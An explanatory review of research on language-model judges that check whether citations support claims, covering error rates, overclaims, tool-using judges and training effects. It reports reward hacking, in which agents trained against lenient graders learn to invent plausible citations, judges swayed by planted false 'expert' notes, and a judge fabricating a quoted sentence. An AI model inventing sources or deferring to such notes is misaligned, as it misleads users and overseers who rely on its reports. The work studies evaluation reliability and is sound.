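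## Can a judge tell whether an open source supports a claim?

A judge that can read the cited page usually catches a claim that the page contradicts. It does worse when the claim is slightly stronger than the page supports, or when the page is on the right subject but doesn't contain the claimed fact. Some judges also reject many sound citations, which makes a report look less accurate than it is.

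### Planted errors in one long report

Leung and colleagues published a benchmark in July 2026 that consists of one long report on 25 subjects, from calculus to Bhutanese music. They generated the text with its sources and then introduced errors of 19 kinds into about 60% of the claims, such as wrong dates, inflated numbers and reversed causes. In a typical case, the report claims that a Taylor series is a finite sum, and that one wrong word makes the claim contradict its source. The report contains 624 claim-citation pairs, and eight judges marked each pair for relevance and support.

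The judges rejected nearly all the edits that turned a claim into its opposite and about 86% of the subtlest edits, which credited the wrong person, understated a number or mixed true and false details. But they also rejected 18.3% to 47.0% of the citations that did support their claims, depending on the judge. The table shows the judges with the lowest and highest rates. The false acceptance rates are calculated from the paper's F1 scores and false rejection rates.

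| Judge | F1 for support | Sound citations rejected | Bad citations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.671 | 18.3% | About 14% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.649 | 47.0% | About 2% |

GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-OSS-120B have almost the same F1 scores but make very different errors. In a report with 80 sound citations and 20 bad ones, GPT-5.4-mini would reject about 15 sound citations and accept three bad ones. GPT-OSS-120B would reject about 38 sound citations and accept at most one bad one. These results count against the view that judges err mainly by accepting bad citations.

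The benchmark is limited because it uses one document and one prompt for each check and has only about 115 sound citations. The false rejection rates of 18.3% and 47.0% therefore represent about 21 and 54 rejected citations.

The labels also started with six models, which judged every pair. A person then reviewed all their verdicts and settled the 115 support decisions on which they disagreed. If the reviewer tended to accept unanimous verdicts, any mistake all six models made would have stayed in the labels. Two of the six, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight judges tested. Opus had the highest F1 for support, although the differences between the eight judges were within the margin of error.

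The labels may also be too strict. Only 18.4% of the citations passed, even though the researchers left about 40% of the claims unedited, so many unedited claims probably had citations that failed. Some of those citations may have been bad, as citations in research agents' reports often are. If the labels wrongly failed others, the judges' actual false rejection rates could be even higher.

### Why judges reject sound citations

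Some of the judges' strictness comes from their instructions. Like Onweller and colleagues' judge, Leung and colleagues' judges had to give 0 if they couldn't verify a fact. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which tests whether quotations from clinical guidelines support medical answers, tells its judge to choose the less favorable verdict when unsure between two. This rule makes sense in medicine, where false reassurance can do harm, but it lowers the measured share of sound citations.

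Unclear instructions can have the same effect. In Leung and colleagues' study, 79.3% of pages were labeled relevant, but the eight judges each passed only 42.9 to 72.0%. The relevance prompt asked whether the page provided supporting information, so judges disagreed about pages that were on topic but contradicted the claim.

A judge may also expect the source to use the same words as the claim. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage about training an "intent classifier", a program that works out what a user wants. The claim citing it said the training data included user questions. The researchers labeled the citation correct because such a program needs user questions, but GPT-6.1-sol marked the claim as only partly supported because the passage didn't mention them. Five of the eight models tested called the citation an error.

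In at least one test, though, judges rejected few sound citations. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *When Citations Mislead?*, gave seven models 3,396 short claims about decisions by New York's highest court, along with the full text of each decision. On average, the models accepted 97.8% of the supported claims. A language model had written those claims directly from the decisions, so they were probably easier to match to the source than an agent's sentence that paraphrases several pages.

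In Kumar and colleagues' tests and Hwang and colleagues' follow-up study, other judges were too lenient even when they saw text from the source. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be too lenient or that it will be too strict.

People make mistakes when they check citations, too. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and model judges on answers from a competition for systems that write from retrieved passages. The judges disagreed mostly about partial support. Some human judges missed statements in the middle or at the end of a passage and marked the answer as unsupported. An independent person who reassessed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. Some citations that a model seems to accept wrongly may therefore have been mislabeled by people.

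### Claims slightly stronger than the source

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Relevant Is Not Warranted*, tested overclaims with a benchmark called ForceBench. It contains 198 pairs of claims. Both claims in a pair cite the same passage, but one stays within what the passage supports and the other is slightly stronger. For example, one passage says that taking valproate, an epilepsy drug, during pregnancy is "associated with" up to a 40% risk of developmental disorders in the child. The sound claim keeps this wording, but the overclaim says the drug "results in" the risk. An association can have other causes, so the passage doesn't justify the stronger claim.

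The pairs cover five kinds of overclaim:

| What changes | What the passage says | Overclaim |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Valproate is associated with a risk | Valproate results in that risk |
| Certainty | Men may have been more susceptible to a plague | Men were more susceptible |
| Scope | A trial tested a treatment for prolonged seizures in children | The trial applied to patients of any age |
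| Time | New Jersey had nine casinos as of 2019 | It has nine casinos now |
| Number | Each Ebola case typically infects 1.5 to 2 other people | Each case infects 2 |

Two research assistants independently reviewed 433 candidate pairs. The researchers accepted 283, then removed some to balance the five kinds. The reviewers considered only what the passage justified, not whether the claim was true.

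Four judges (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Flash) scored each claim separately. Under an ordinary prompt to judge whether the passage supported the claim, they gave 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for anything else. They scored the overclaim at least as high as the sound claim in 374 of 792 comparisons (47.2%).

A second prompt asked the judges for the strongest claim the passage justified and whether the given claim went beyond it. This cut the failure rate to 24.5%. The prompt also named the five kinds of overclaim, which could have given the judges an unfair hint, but a version without the list had the same failure rate. A prompt that instead told the judges to focus on matters such as clear writing and the authority of the source had a failure rate of 50.9%. The improvement therefore seems to have come from asking about the strength of the claim.

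These failure rates count ties as failures, so they are not false acceptance rates. In a tie, the judge may have accepted both claims, rejected both, or given both partial credit. The second prompt allowed only scores of 0 and 1, and the average gap of 0.754 implies that the overclaim scored higher in only about one of the 792 comparisons. Almost all the other failures were ties or unusable answers.

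A program that only counted the words shared by claim and passage failed on 32.8% of pairs, fewer than the judges did under the ordinary prompt. This is partly because its scores can take many values, so two claims rarely tie. Its lower failure rate doesn't make it a better judge of support.

The judges did best on changes to the relationship, which often replace an obvious word such as "associated". They had more trouble with changes to certainty, dates and numbers. Wang and colleagues chose passages in which a small change would matter, so their results don't show how often agents write overclaims or how many of them graders miss in practice.

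### Contradictions and omissions

ForceBench and Leung and colleagues' test define success differently, which could explain why their results seem to conflict. Leung and colleagues found that judges caught at least about 86% of each of 19 kinds of error, including exaggerations and overgeneralizations. But their test counts any rejection of an edited claim as a success, even if the judge would also have rejected the original. ForceBench requires the judge to score the sound claim higher than the other claim in the pair. A judge that rejected everything would therefore catch all of Leung and colleagues' edits but fail on every ForceBench pair.

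The errors also differ. Many of Leung and colleagues' edits contradict the page, while the sentence "men were more susceptible" only overstates a passage saying that they may have been. To catch that error, the judge has to notice that the passage makes a weaker claim.

In Demir and Canbaz's tests, the models accepted an average of 4.3% of claims that the court's decision contradicted and 15.4% of claims that it neither supported nor contradicted. Of the claims in that second group, Llama 3.3 70B accepted 48.8%, and without it the average would be about 10%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, accepted 3.7%.

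The models were good at catching overclaims that the decision ruled out. They correctly classified 97% of claims that removed or changed a condition, for example by turning "admissible if" into "admissible regardless of". They did worst on claims that mentioned a plausible earlier case the decision never cited, classifying only 72% correctly.

Background knowledge caused some of the errors. One claim described an appeal as involving "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The cited decision gave only the section number of the traffic law, but models accepted the claim, apparently using background knowledge of what that section covered. A lawyer might accept this citation too, but a model that fills gaps from memory can also accept facts that the page doesn't contain.

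A page on the right subject can similarly mislead a judge. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) tested 14 model configurations on American court opinions and legal briefs in which citations had been changed. The models read the passage containing the citation and the text of the cited page or document. The table shows the results for court opinions.

| Citation | Rejected by the models |
|---|---|
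| Unrelated case | 94.8 to 99.8% |
| Different case cited earlier in the same opinion | 73.6 to 93.0% |
| Wrong page of the right case | 36.5 to 60.6% |
| Original citation | 4.1 to 43.7% |

The models missed between 39% and 64% of the wrong pages in court opinions, and between 17% and 49% in legal briefs. Verma treated the original citations as sound but didn't check each one by hand. No configuration had both a low false rejection rate and a high rate of catching wrong pages. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected the fewest original citations in court opinions, but it also caught the fewest wrong pages.

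In one case, the text quoted a ruling that statements "must be analyzed in context". GPT-5 accepted a page about competition among Atlantic City casinos as the source, and claimed the page contained a sentence that it had invented. For about two-thirds of the wrong pages it accepted, GPT-5 wrote that the page explicitly stated the claim, which would reassure someone who read only its explanations.

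Some of the wrong pages may have supported the claim by chance. Three legal analysts agreed with 84 to 88% of the labels in a small sample, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower. Even so, graders of research reports could miss the same kind of error. An agent that has read many pages about free buses in Norhaven could easily cite the wrong one, and the judge might accept it because it covers the right town and subject.

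### Do newer judges do better?

Liu, Zhou and colleagues tested newer judges, including GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 1,453 citations from scientific writing. Researchers had labeled each citation as correct or as one of nine kinds of error. When the models reasoned before answering, they scored between 91.8% and 96.7% on the simpler question of whether a citation was correct. This score is macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for recognizing correct and incorrect citations.

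However, the published figures are inconsistent. The paper gives F1 scores of 0.78 to 0.86 for recognizing correct citations, based on the same verdicts. Even if the other F1 score were perfect, the average of the two couldn't exceed 93%, but the published average is higher for seven of the eight models.

The overall score is also a poor measure of how well the models catch overclaims. Of the 949 incorrect citations, 431 were to passages with no support for the claim, which the models identified easily. Only 74 were overgeneralizations, and the F1 scores on these ranged from 0.28 to 0.53. These low scores may understate how often the models rejected overgeneralizations, because a model that labeled one as a different kind of error still rejected the citation.

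In some cases, the judge identified a discrepancy but accepted the claim anyway. One claim said that a new dataset had 300 more annotations than an older one. Claude Sonnet 5.5 calculated a difference of 278 from the source, but accepted 300 as a reasonable approximation. Many readers would agree, so a grader needs a rule for how exact a number must be.

### Does a more specific question help?

ForceBench suggests that it does. Under the second prompt, the judges accepted the sound claim and rejected the overclaim in about three-quarters of comparisons, which they couldn't have done just by rejecting more claims.

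Verma's results are less encouraging. His stricter prompt told the models to check that quoted words appeared on the page and not to accept a page merely because it was on the right subject. They caught more wrong pages in court opinions, but they also rejected more of the original citations:

| Model | Wrong pages caught, ordinary prompt | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Original citations rejected, ordinary prompt | Original citations rejected, stricter prompt |
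|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 51.5% | 4.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 68.8% | 11.6% | 16.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 77.9% | 11.9% | 36.4% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 15 points, and its false rejections rose by one point. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about 19 points, but its false rejections rose by more than 24. The same change to a prompt can therefore be worthwhile for one judge but not for another.

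*ScientistCrew* (2026), a system of agents that write and check scientific papers, uses separate auditors for citations and claims. In a small test, its developers planted citations to the wrong paper and claims broader than their evidence. The auditors caught all of these errors in all three repetitions, with two false alarms about unaltered claims and none about unaltered citations. Because the developers chose the errors, the auditors might do less well on a research agent's own mistakes.

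### Correcting a score for the judge's errors

Suppose that 80% of a report's citations are sound, and that the judge has a false rejection rate of 30% and a false acceptance rate of 10%. It passes 70% of the sound citations and 10% of the bad ones:

reported accuracy = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58

The grader reports a citation accuracy of 58%, which is 22 points too low. A judge like this would make the low support scores of deployed research agents even lower than they should be.

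If the developer knows both error rates, a simple formula recovers the true figure:

true accuracy = (reported accuracy − false acceptance rate) ÷ (1 − false rejection rate − false acceptance rate)

true accuracy = (0.58 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.30 − 0.10) = 0.80

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. The correction only works if the two error rates add up to less than 100%.

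With these error rates, the same judge scores a report too low when more than 25% of its citations are sound and too high when fewer are. It also makes systems look more alike. If 60% of another system's citations were sound, that system would score 46%, and the gap between the two systems would shrink from 20 points to 12.

To use the correction, people have to label some citations and compare their labels with the judge's verdicts. If they labeled 100 sound and 100 bad citations in this example, the corrected figure of 80% would still be uncertain by about 12 points in either direction, however many other citations the judge graded. Most of this uncertainty comes from the false rejection rate, so labeling more sound citations than bad ones would narrow the range.

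Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labeled sample and the report have different shares of sound citations, but the judge must make errors at the same rates on both. Using error rates from a different test can give very different answers. The table shows the results of applying several sets of rates to the same reported accuracy of 58%.

| Source of the error rates | False rejection | False acceptance | Corrected accuracy |
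|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 30% | 10% | 80% |
| Demir and Canbaz, average of seven models | 2.2% | 8.0% | 56% |
| Leung and colleagues, GPT-5.4-mini | 18.3% | 14% | 65% |
| Leung and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B | 47.0% | 2.4% | 110% |

Citation accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the developer can at least tell from the 110% in the last row that the rates don't fit this report. Although the 56% and 65% look plausible, they are just as wrong.

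Using the same judge for every system can still rank them wrongly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two models' answers to biology exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind, because that judge was much worse at telling right from wrong in Gemma's answers. Correcting both models' scores with the same set of error rates increased Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 points.

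The test measured correct answers, not citations, but the same thing could happen with research agents if one paraphrases more or cites longer pages than another. A developer comparing agents should have people label a sample of each agent's citations. If the judge's error rates clearly differ between agents, the correction should use each agent's own rates.

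## Does a judge that can look things up check more reliably?

A judge that can look things up can catch errors that the cited page doesn't reveal, such as a false claim on the page itself. But it can also rely too heavily on what it finds, or on finding nothing. In recent tests, incomplete records and false notes led judges to wrong verdicts even when the judges had the right evidence.

### How a judge looks things up

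*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, writes an ordinary judge as a function:

verdict = J(x, C)

Here x is the work under review and C is the context that comes with it, such as a rubric or a cited page. An ordinary judge can't add to C, but a judge with tools can search, read the results and search again before it gives a verdict.

The judge in *DeepResearchEval* (2026) works this way on research reports. It is instructed to pick out the key statements that public sources could confirm, especially numbers, dates and events, and to search for evidence on each. It marks a statement "Right" if reliable sources agree with it, "Wrong" if they contradict it or it is partly inaccurate, and "Unknown" if the judge can't find enough information. It also records the address and an excerpt of each source so that a person can check the verdict. A judge like this could look beyond the Norhaven council's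 page and might find a university study that measured a much smaller fall in traffic.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) describes a judge that checks legal citations. It first looks for a case in CourtListener, a database of American court opinions, and searches the web if that fails. It then downloads the opinion and searches the text to find the quoted words and the page they are on. A search like this would have exposed the sentence that GPT-5 invented in Verma's test.

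With these tools, a judge can check whether a cited work exists, whether sources other than the cited page support a claim, and whether a newer document has replaced the cited one.

*AJ-Bench* (2026) gives the best evidence that tools help. It compared the same models with and without tools on tasks involving web search, data systems and office software. Tools improved their results by about 13 percentage points on average, and weaker models with tools did about as well as the best models without them. In many of these tasks, though, the judge could inspect the file or database that an agent had changed, whereas a judge of research reports usually finds only another document, which may also be wrong.

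### Does the cited work exist?

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs and language models on 2,526 references, mostly to machine-learning papers. The faulty references had 14 kinds of error, from invented papers to swapped authors, and the researchers made most of them by altering real references. The table shows results for 1,119 of the 2,526 references. Its last column is the false rejection rate, which Kim and colleagues call the false positive rate because they count a flagged reference as a positive.

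| Checker | Faulty references caught | Valid references rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 without lookups | 83.7% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.1 searching three databases | 96.7% | 47.8% |
| bibtex-updater, a program with fixed rules | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| GPT-5.1 given bibtex-updater's findings | 84.3% | 14.4% |
| bibtex-updater first, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

With access to databases, GPT-5.1 caught more faulty references but also rejected more valid ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6's false rejection rate rose even more, from 12.7% to 43.1%, when it could call bibtex-updater whenever it chose. Kim and colleagues explain that the models tended to reject a reference as soon as one lookup found no match. No database covers every paper, so real papers are often missing from one of them.

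These false rejections matter most when faulty references are rare. If 20 of 1,000 references were faulty, GPT-5.1 with databases would catch about 19 of them and reject about 468 valid ones. The two-stage system in the last row would catch nearly all 20 and reject about 36 valid ones.

The two-stage system does better because its first stage can return "uncertain", and only the uncertain cases go to the language model. However, Kim and colleagues developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark, so they treat its results as an upper bound. In a test on biomedical papers, the program left 71% of the valid references unresolved. Adding the second stage resolved all of them, but the false rejection rate was 18.9%.

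A judge can also ignore accurate lookup results. When GPT-5.1 received findings from the program bibtex-updater in its prompt, it caught only 47.8% of the references with swapped authors, while the program alone caught 98.5%. GPT-5.1 often overrode the program when the two disagreed.

### What counts as a fabricated reference?

In four of HALLMARK's 14 kinds of error, the citation describes a real work inaccurately, for example by naming the wrong conference, so a reader could still find the paper. Kim and colleagues therefore scored 20 configurations, each a model or program with a particular setup, in three ways. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and about 0 for random ones.

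| How the four kinds count | Two-stage system | bibtex-updater alone |
|---|---|---|
| As faulty references | 0.941 | 0.738 |
| Left out of the test | 0.936 | 0.845 |
| As valid references, so that flagging them is a mistake | 0.668 | 0.688 |

Leaving out the four kinds of reference changed the rank of 12 of the 20 configurations. Counting them as valid changed the rank of 16 and put bibtex-updater first. The two-stage system had flagged 99.3% of these references and bibtex-updater 59.7%, so the two-stage system lost more when those flags became mistakes.

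Scientific conferences also disagree on what counts as a hallucinated reference. Under the 2026 instructions for ICML, a machine-learning conference, a wrong venue or a swapped author list doesn't make a reference hallucinated. ICLR, another machine-learning conference, counted references with "egregiously incorrect" details as hallucinated. *CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a still broader definition. Its checker searches its memory of verified references, then the web and scholarly databases. It labels a reference fake if no record exists or if any main detail fails to match, though it allows some variation in name formats and some differences between a preprint and its published version.

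A grader of research reports should therefore count invented works and wrong details separately, because an agent that names the wrong conference may still have read the paper.

### Is the cited document still current?

A citation can mislead even when the document is real and supports the claim, if a newer document has replaced it. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges detect this. They used Requests for Comments (RFCs), the numbered documents that define internet standards, because the publisher keeps an exact index of which RFC replaced which.

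The researchers chose 48 cases in which a newer RFC had replaced an older one. For each, they wrote a question asking which document specified a standard on a given date, and an answer that cited the older RFC. They gave the judge both RFCs' titles, dates and abstracts, after removing any sentence in the abstracts that mentioned the replacement. In most conditions, they also gave it a line from a record of replacements. This line resembled what a database lookup would return, though the judge didn't run a search itself.

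With a correct record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. The researchers then removed half the links from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as still in force. The table shows how many of the 24 citations to those RFCs each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record says "in force" | Record says "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled as an unverified note | Record with a warning that it is incomplete |
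|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

Every judge did worse with the incomplete record, although it could still read the two documents. Gemini had caught 23 of the 24 citations from the texts alone, but it missed 22 of those 23 when it also had the record. A simple program that looked up each RFC in the same record would have caught none of the 24, so Gemini and Gemma did little better than the program would have. The same thing happened when the researchers removed a second random set of links, half of which were also in the first set.

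Even a true statement in the record could mislead the judges. They missed far more outdated citations when the record correctly read "No replacement recorded" than when they had no record, and they usually passed the answer without comment.

The judges' trust in the record was reasonable, since nothing in the prompt suggested it had gaps. They also had no way to report that the record conflicted with the documents. When Shah and colleagues added that option in a later test, Gemini used it for 14 of the 24 citations. The other three judges used it for three or fewer, so the answer format doesn't explain most of their misses.

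### Did the judges give the right reasons?

A judge could catch many outdated citations just by objecting to every old document. Shah and colleagues therefore counted a catch only if the judge said the cited RFC had been replaced. They also gave the judge the same answers but changed the date in the question to an earlier one, when the old RFC was still correct.

In a pilot study, testing with the earlier dates showed that Qwen 2.5 32B was a weak judge. It caught 42 of the 48 outdated citations but also rejected 43 of the 48 answers that were correct on their date. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced those false rejections to five. The four judges in the main study rarely made this mistake.

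In another control, the answer cited an older RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. Working from the texts alone, the judges wrongly described between six and nine of these 48 RFCs as replaced, and in every error the two documents had nearly identical titles. The judges seem to have treated similar titles as evidence of replacement. That works fairly well for RFCs, which often keep the title of the document they replace, but it may fail for contracts or regulations that don't.

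In the same control, GPT-5.5 and Gemini did not wrongly describe any of the updated RFCs as replaced when they had the damaged record and no warning about it, because the record correctly listed those RFCs as in force. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly described eight as replaced and Gemini six, the same numbers as when they had no record. The warning restored most of the catches that Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude had lost, although Claude's improvement was not statistically significant. But it seems to have made the judges rely on the texts again rather than weigh the texts against the record.

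### Can a false note outweigh what the judge finds?

Earlier tests found that fake citations and labels such as "expert" can sway judges that have no tools. A judge that can inspect the evidence should be harder to mislead. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Grounded but Not Immune*, using judges that could query databases, open files, run code or search the web, depending on the task.

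Each judge assessed a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with a note in the judge's instructions saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and confidently reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong.

| Judge | Databases | Files | Web research | Command-line tasks | Software fixes | All tasks |
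|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 40% | 36% | 39% | 37% | 38% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 48% | 29% | 6% | 14% | 36% | 28% |
| Qwen3-235B | 77% | 57% | 14% | 33% | 12% | 24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 10% | 27% | 18% | 3% | 11% |

Software fixes make up about half of all the tasks, so they strongly affect the last column. Qwen's 77% is 36 of only 47 verdicts. Opus was the most accurate judge without the false note but lost the largest share of its correct verdicts when it was added, so a judge's accuracy without the note doesn't show how well it resists one.

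In one database task, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a table. Without a note, the judge confirmed that the table held all 200 records and passed the work with a confidence of 0.99. When given a note attributed to an expert saying that the agent had failed, the judge again found all 200 records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but it deferred to the expert and failed the work with a confidence of 0.7.

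The judge made a similar reversal over a citation in a web research task. An agent's answer about films named a Wikipedia page and gave it a footnote, but didn't include the web address. The judge passed the answer in all three runs without the note, in one case reasoning that the reference implied the address, and failed it in all three runs with the note. In the pair of runs that the paper describes, the judge looked at the same pages both times and differed only in how it interpreted the missing address.

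According to a panel of three language models, Claude Opus had reached the right conclusion before siding with the note in 75% of its overturned verdicts, as had Claude Sonnet in 67% of its own. The smaller models more often stopped searching early or invented a reason to agree with it.

False notes more often led judges to reject good work than to accept bad work. In web research, notes claiming failure overturned 53% of correct passing verdicts, while notes claiming success overturned 14% of correct failing ones. Even a note saying its writer had "only skimmed" the work changed 11% of correct verdicts on average, compared with 31% for the confident note.

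Brown and colleagues then gave Sonnet a one-sentence instruction saying that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should reach its own conclusion. This cut the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also cut the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%.

Notes like these can easily end up in a grader's input. A developer might pass along a verdict from a cheaper judge, or a research agent might write in its trajectory that it has verified every source. Notes in the trajectory had about half the effect of notes in the judge's instructions, but they still changed some verdicts.

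### Does the search or the judge cause the errors?

A judge with tools can also go wrong because it never finds the right evidence. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) traced evidence from search to verdict for 293 claims. About two thirds of the claims came from FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which are based on Wikipedia, and the rest came from AVeriTeC, which pairs real-world claims with evidence from the web.

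Their system searched a collection of documents and passed up to eight passages to a judge, Qwen 3.5 9B. A program then applied rules that could change the verdict to "not enough information", for example if the judge hadn't marked any passage as supporting its original verdict. The researchers first used small collections containing only the evidence human annotators had chosen. They then used all of Wikipedia, or the full set of archived web pages for each AVeriTeC claim. The table covers errors on claims for which the annotators had found evidence.

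| What happened | Errors with small collections | Errors with full collections |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence was missing from the collection | 0 | 37 (41%) |
| Search missed evidence in the collection | 0 | 28 (31%) |
| Search found the evidence but the system didn't pass it on | 2 (3%) | 3 (3%) |
| Technical failure | 4 (6%) | 2 (2%) |
| Judge received the evidence but the final verdict was wrong | 56 (90%) | 20 (22%) |
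| Total | 62 | 90 |

When the evidence was easy to find, almost all the errors came after the search. With the full collections, 72% of the errors involved evidence that was missing or that the search didn't find. These shares don't prove what caused each error, because other pages might have supported a correct verdict. For AVeriTeC's full collections, evidence also counted as found if the system had a passage from every page the annotators cited, even if it was the wrong passage.

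Search control means deciding what to search for and when to stop. The table doesn't list a separate share for it, so the researchers compared methods on the same claims. With the full collections, an agent that chose its own searches made eight to eleven model calls per claim, while a single search needed about one. The agent's accuracy was 4 points higher than the single search's on FEVER, 5.4 lower on FEVER 2.0 and 6 higher on AVeriTeC. On another 714 Wikipedia claims, it was 1.5 points lower. All four differences were within the margin of error, so the extra searching showed no clear benefit.

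The program's rules caused some of the errors that came after the search. In 33 cases with the small collections, the judge received complete evidence for a clear verdict, but the system answered "not enough information". The judge chose that answer in 15 cases, and the rules imposed it in the other 18. The program applied one rule, meant for claims about what someone said, to "35% of revenue goes to states" because it treated "states" as a verb. On AVeriTeC, the rules lowered accuracy from 71% to 65%.

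With more material, the judge also declared claims supported or refuted too often. The annotators labeled 65 of the Wikipedia claims "not enough information". The judge got 49 of these right with the small collections but only 14 with all of Wikipedia, where it found pages on the subject and usually gave one of the other two verdicts. Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether these verdicts were justified, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong.

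The main judge was a small model. The judges that grade research reports are often much stronger and would probably make fewer mistakes with the same evidence, but they couldn't use a page that the search never found.

### When does a lookup count as evidence?

A lookup is most useful when the source can settle the question directly. A database query can show that 200 records are in a table, and a text search can show that a quotation is on a page. A judge can recalculate the 12% fall from the Norhaven council's traffic counts. Counting five news stories as five confirmations of that figure would be a mistake if they all repeat it from the council's press release, because they add no new evidence about the traffic.

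Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match. The council's evaluation might be missing from a catalogue of scientific papers because the catalogue doesn't cover local government. Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if several databases lack it or its details conflict with a record, and sending the remaining doubtful cases to a person. Similarly, a grader checking whether something is still current can treat "no replacement found" as unknown unless the record is known to be complete.

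Earlier verdicts need different treatment because they can change how a judge reads evidence it has already found. A grader could hide them until the judge has recorded its own verdict, then show them and ask the judge to explain any disagreement. That would keep the earlier verdicts from influencing the judge's first verdict, while still letting the judge use them to find something it had missed.

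Developers can also test whether their judge does more than repeat its source. Shah and colleagues suggest deleting some entries from a record and comparing the judge's verdicts on the affected citations before and after the deletion. If the judge then catches no more errors than a simple lookup would, its verdicts on those citations are only as reliable as the record.

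## Does training against these graders produce plausible citations?

Training can teach an agent to write citations that only look right, but how likely this is depends on what the grader is given. The most detailed study found that models fabricate citations far more often after developers train them to answer users, though it couldn't show that rewards were the reason. In two other projects, agents backed up more of their claims when their reward depended on text they had retrieved.

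### How a reward could favor invented sources

Developers often train research agents with reinforcement learning. The agent writes several answers to the same question, a grader scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), sets the direction and strength of each adjustment with a simple formula:

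advantage = (answer's score − group's average score) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

In the social media example from Sharma and colleagues' rubric, a report with uncited blanket statements scored 50% on three criteria, and one that cited studies for those statements scored 100%, whether the studies were real or invented. Suppose an agent writes four reports: two without citations, one with real studies and one with invented ones. The average score is 75% and the standard deviation is 25 points, so the uncited reports get an advantage of −1 and both cited reports get +1. Training then encourages citing invented studies as strongly as citing real ones.

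Inventing studies scores higher on average than looking for real ones, because a search may find nothing or the agent may run out of tool calls. If half of the agent's attempts to find evidence leave the statements uncited, looking for it scores 75% on average, while inventing it always scores 100%. If the judge opened the sources and treated invented studies as missing, inventing them would score only 50%.

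Learning to invent plausible citations would be reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training measure while doing worse at what the measure is meant to track. It can only start if the agent already sometimes invents citations, because training reinforces answers the agent produces.

### Fabrication before and after post-training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared three base models and three later training stages of each, 12 open models in all. None could search the web. A base model has only learned to continue text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually by training it to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and then to produce the kinds of answer that people or other models preferred (preference optimization).

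Naboulsi registered the predictions publicly in May 2026, before any model had answered. The 900 questions covered US federal case law, scientific papers and medicine. Of these, 300 concerned well-known works, and 300 concerned real works that only 2 to 49 later works had cited, so the models probably couldn't recall them. The other 300 had no correct source, because Naboulsi had made up their subjects and searched several databases for near matches.

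Each model answered every question under four prompts. One was the question alone, and the others added a request for at least two academic citations, an invitation to admit uncertainty, or a request for a long answer that didn't mention sources. This produced 43,200 answers with 40,840 citations. A program looked up each citation in databases, and a judge with web search examined the ones the program couldn't confirm. An answer counted as fabricated if any of its citations was fabricated, so an answer without citations counted as honest.

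On questions about obscure works, the share of fabricated answers rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. The table shows how often models cited anything at each stage, and the odds of a fabricated answer relative to the base models.

| Stage | Answers with a citation | Odds of a fabricated answer, relative to base |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5 to 21% | 1 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 55 to 67% | 10.0 |
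| After preference optimization | 76 to 84% | 17.1 |
| Final release | 76 to 84% | 17.0 |

The base models seldom cited anything, so their low rate doesn't show that they were more careful. Most of the rise had happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples and gets no reward for its own answers. Reward hacking can't easily explain that part of the rise, unless whoever chose the examples favored answers with many citations.

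The prompts had a large effect too:

| Models | Question alone | Asked for two citations | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 |

Asking for citations more than doubled the fabrication rate in post-trained models, while the base models mostly stopped citing. The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Asking for a long answer raised the post-trained models' rate only to about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the effect.

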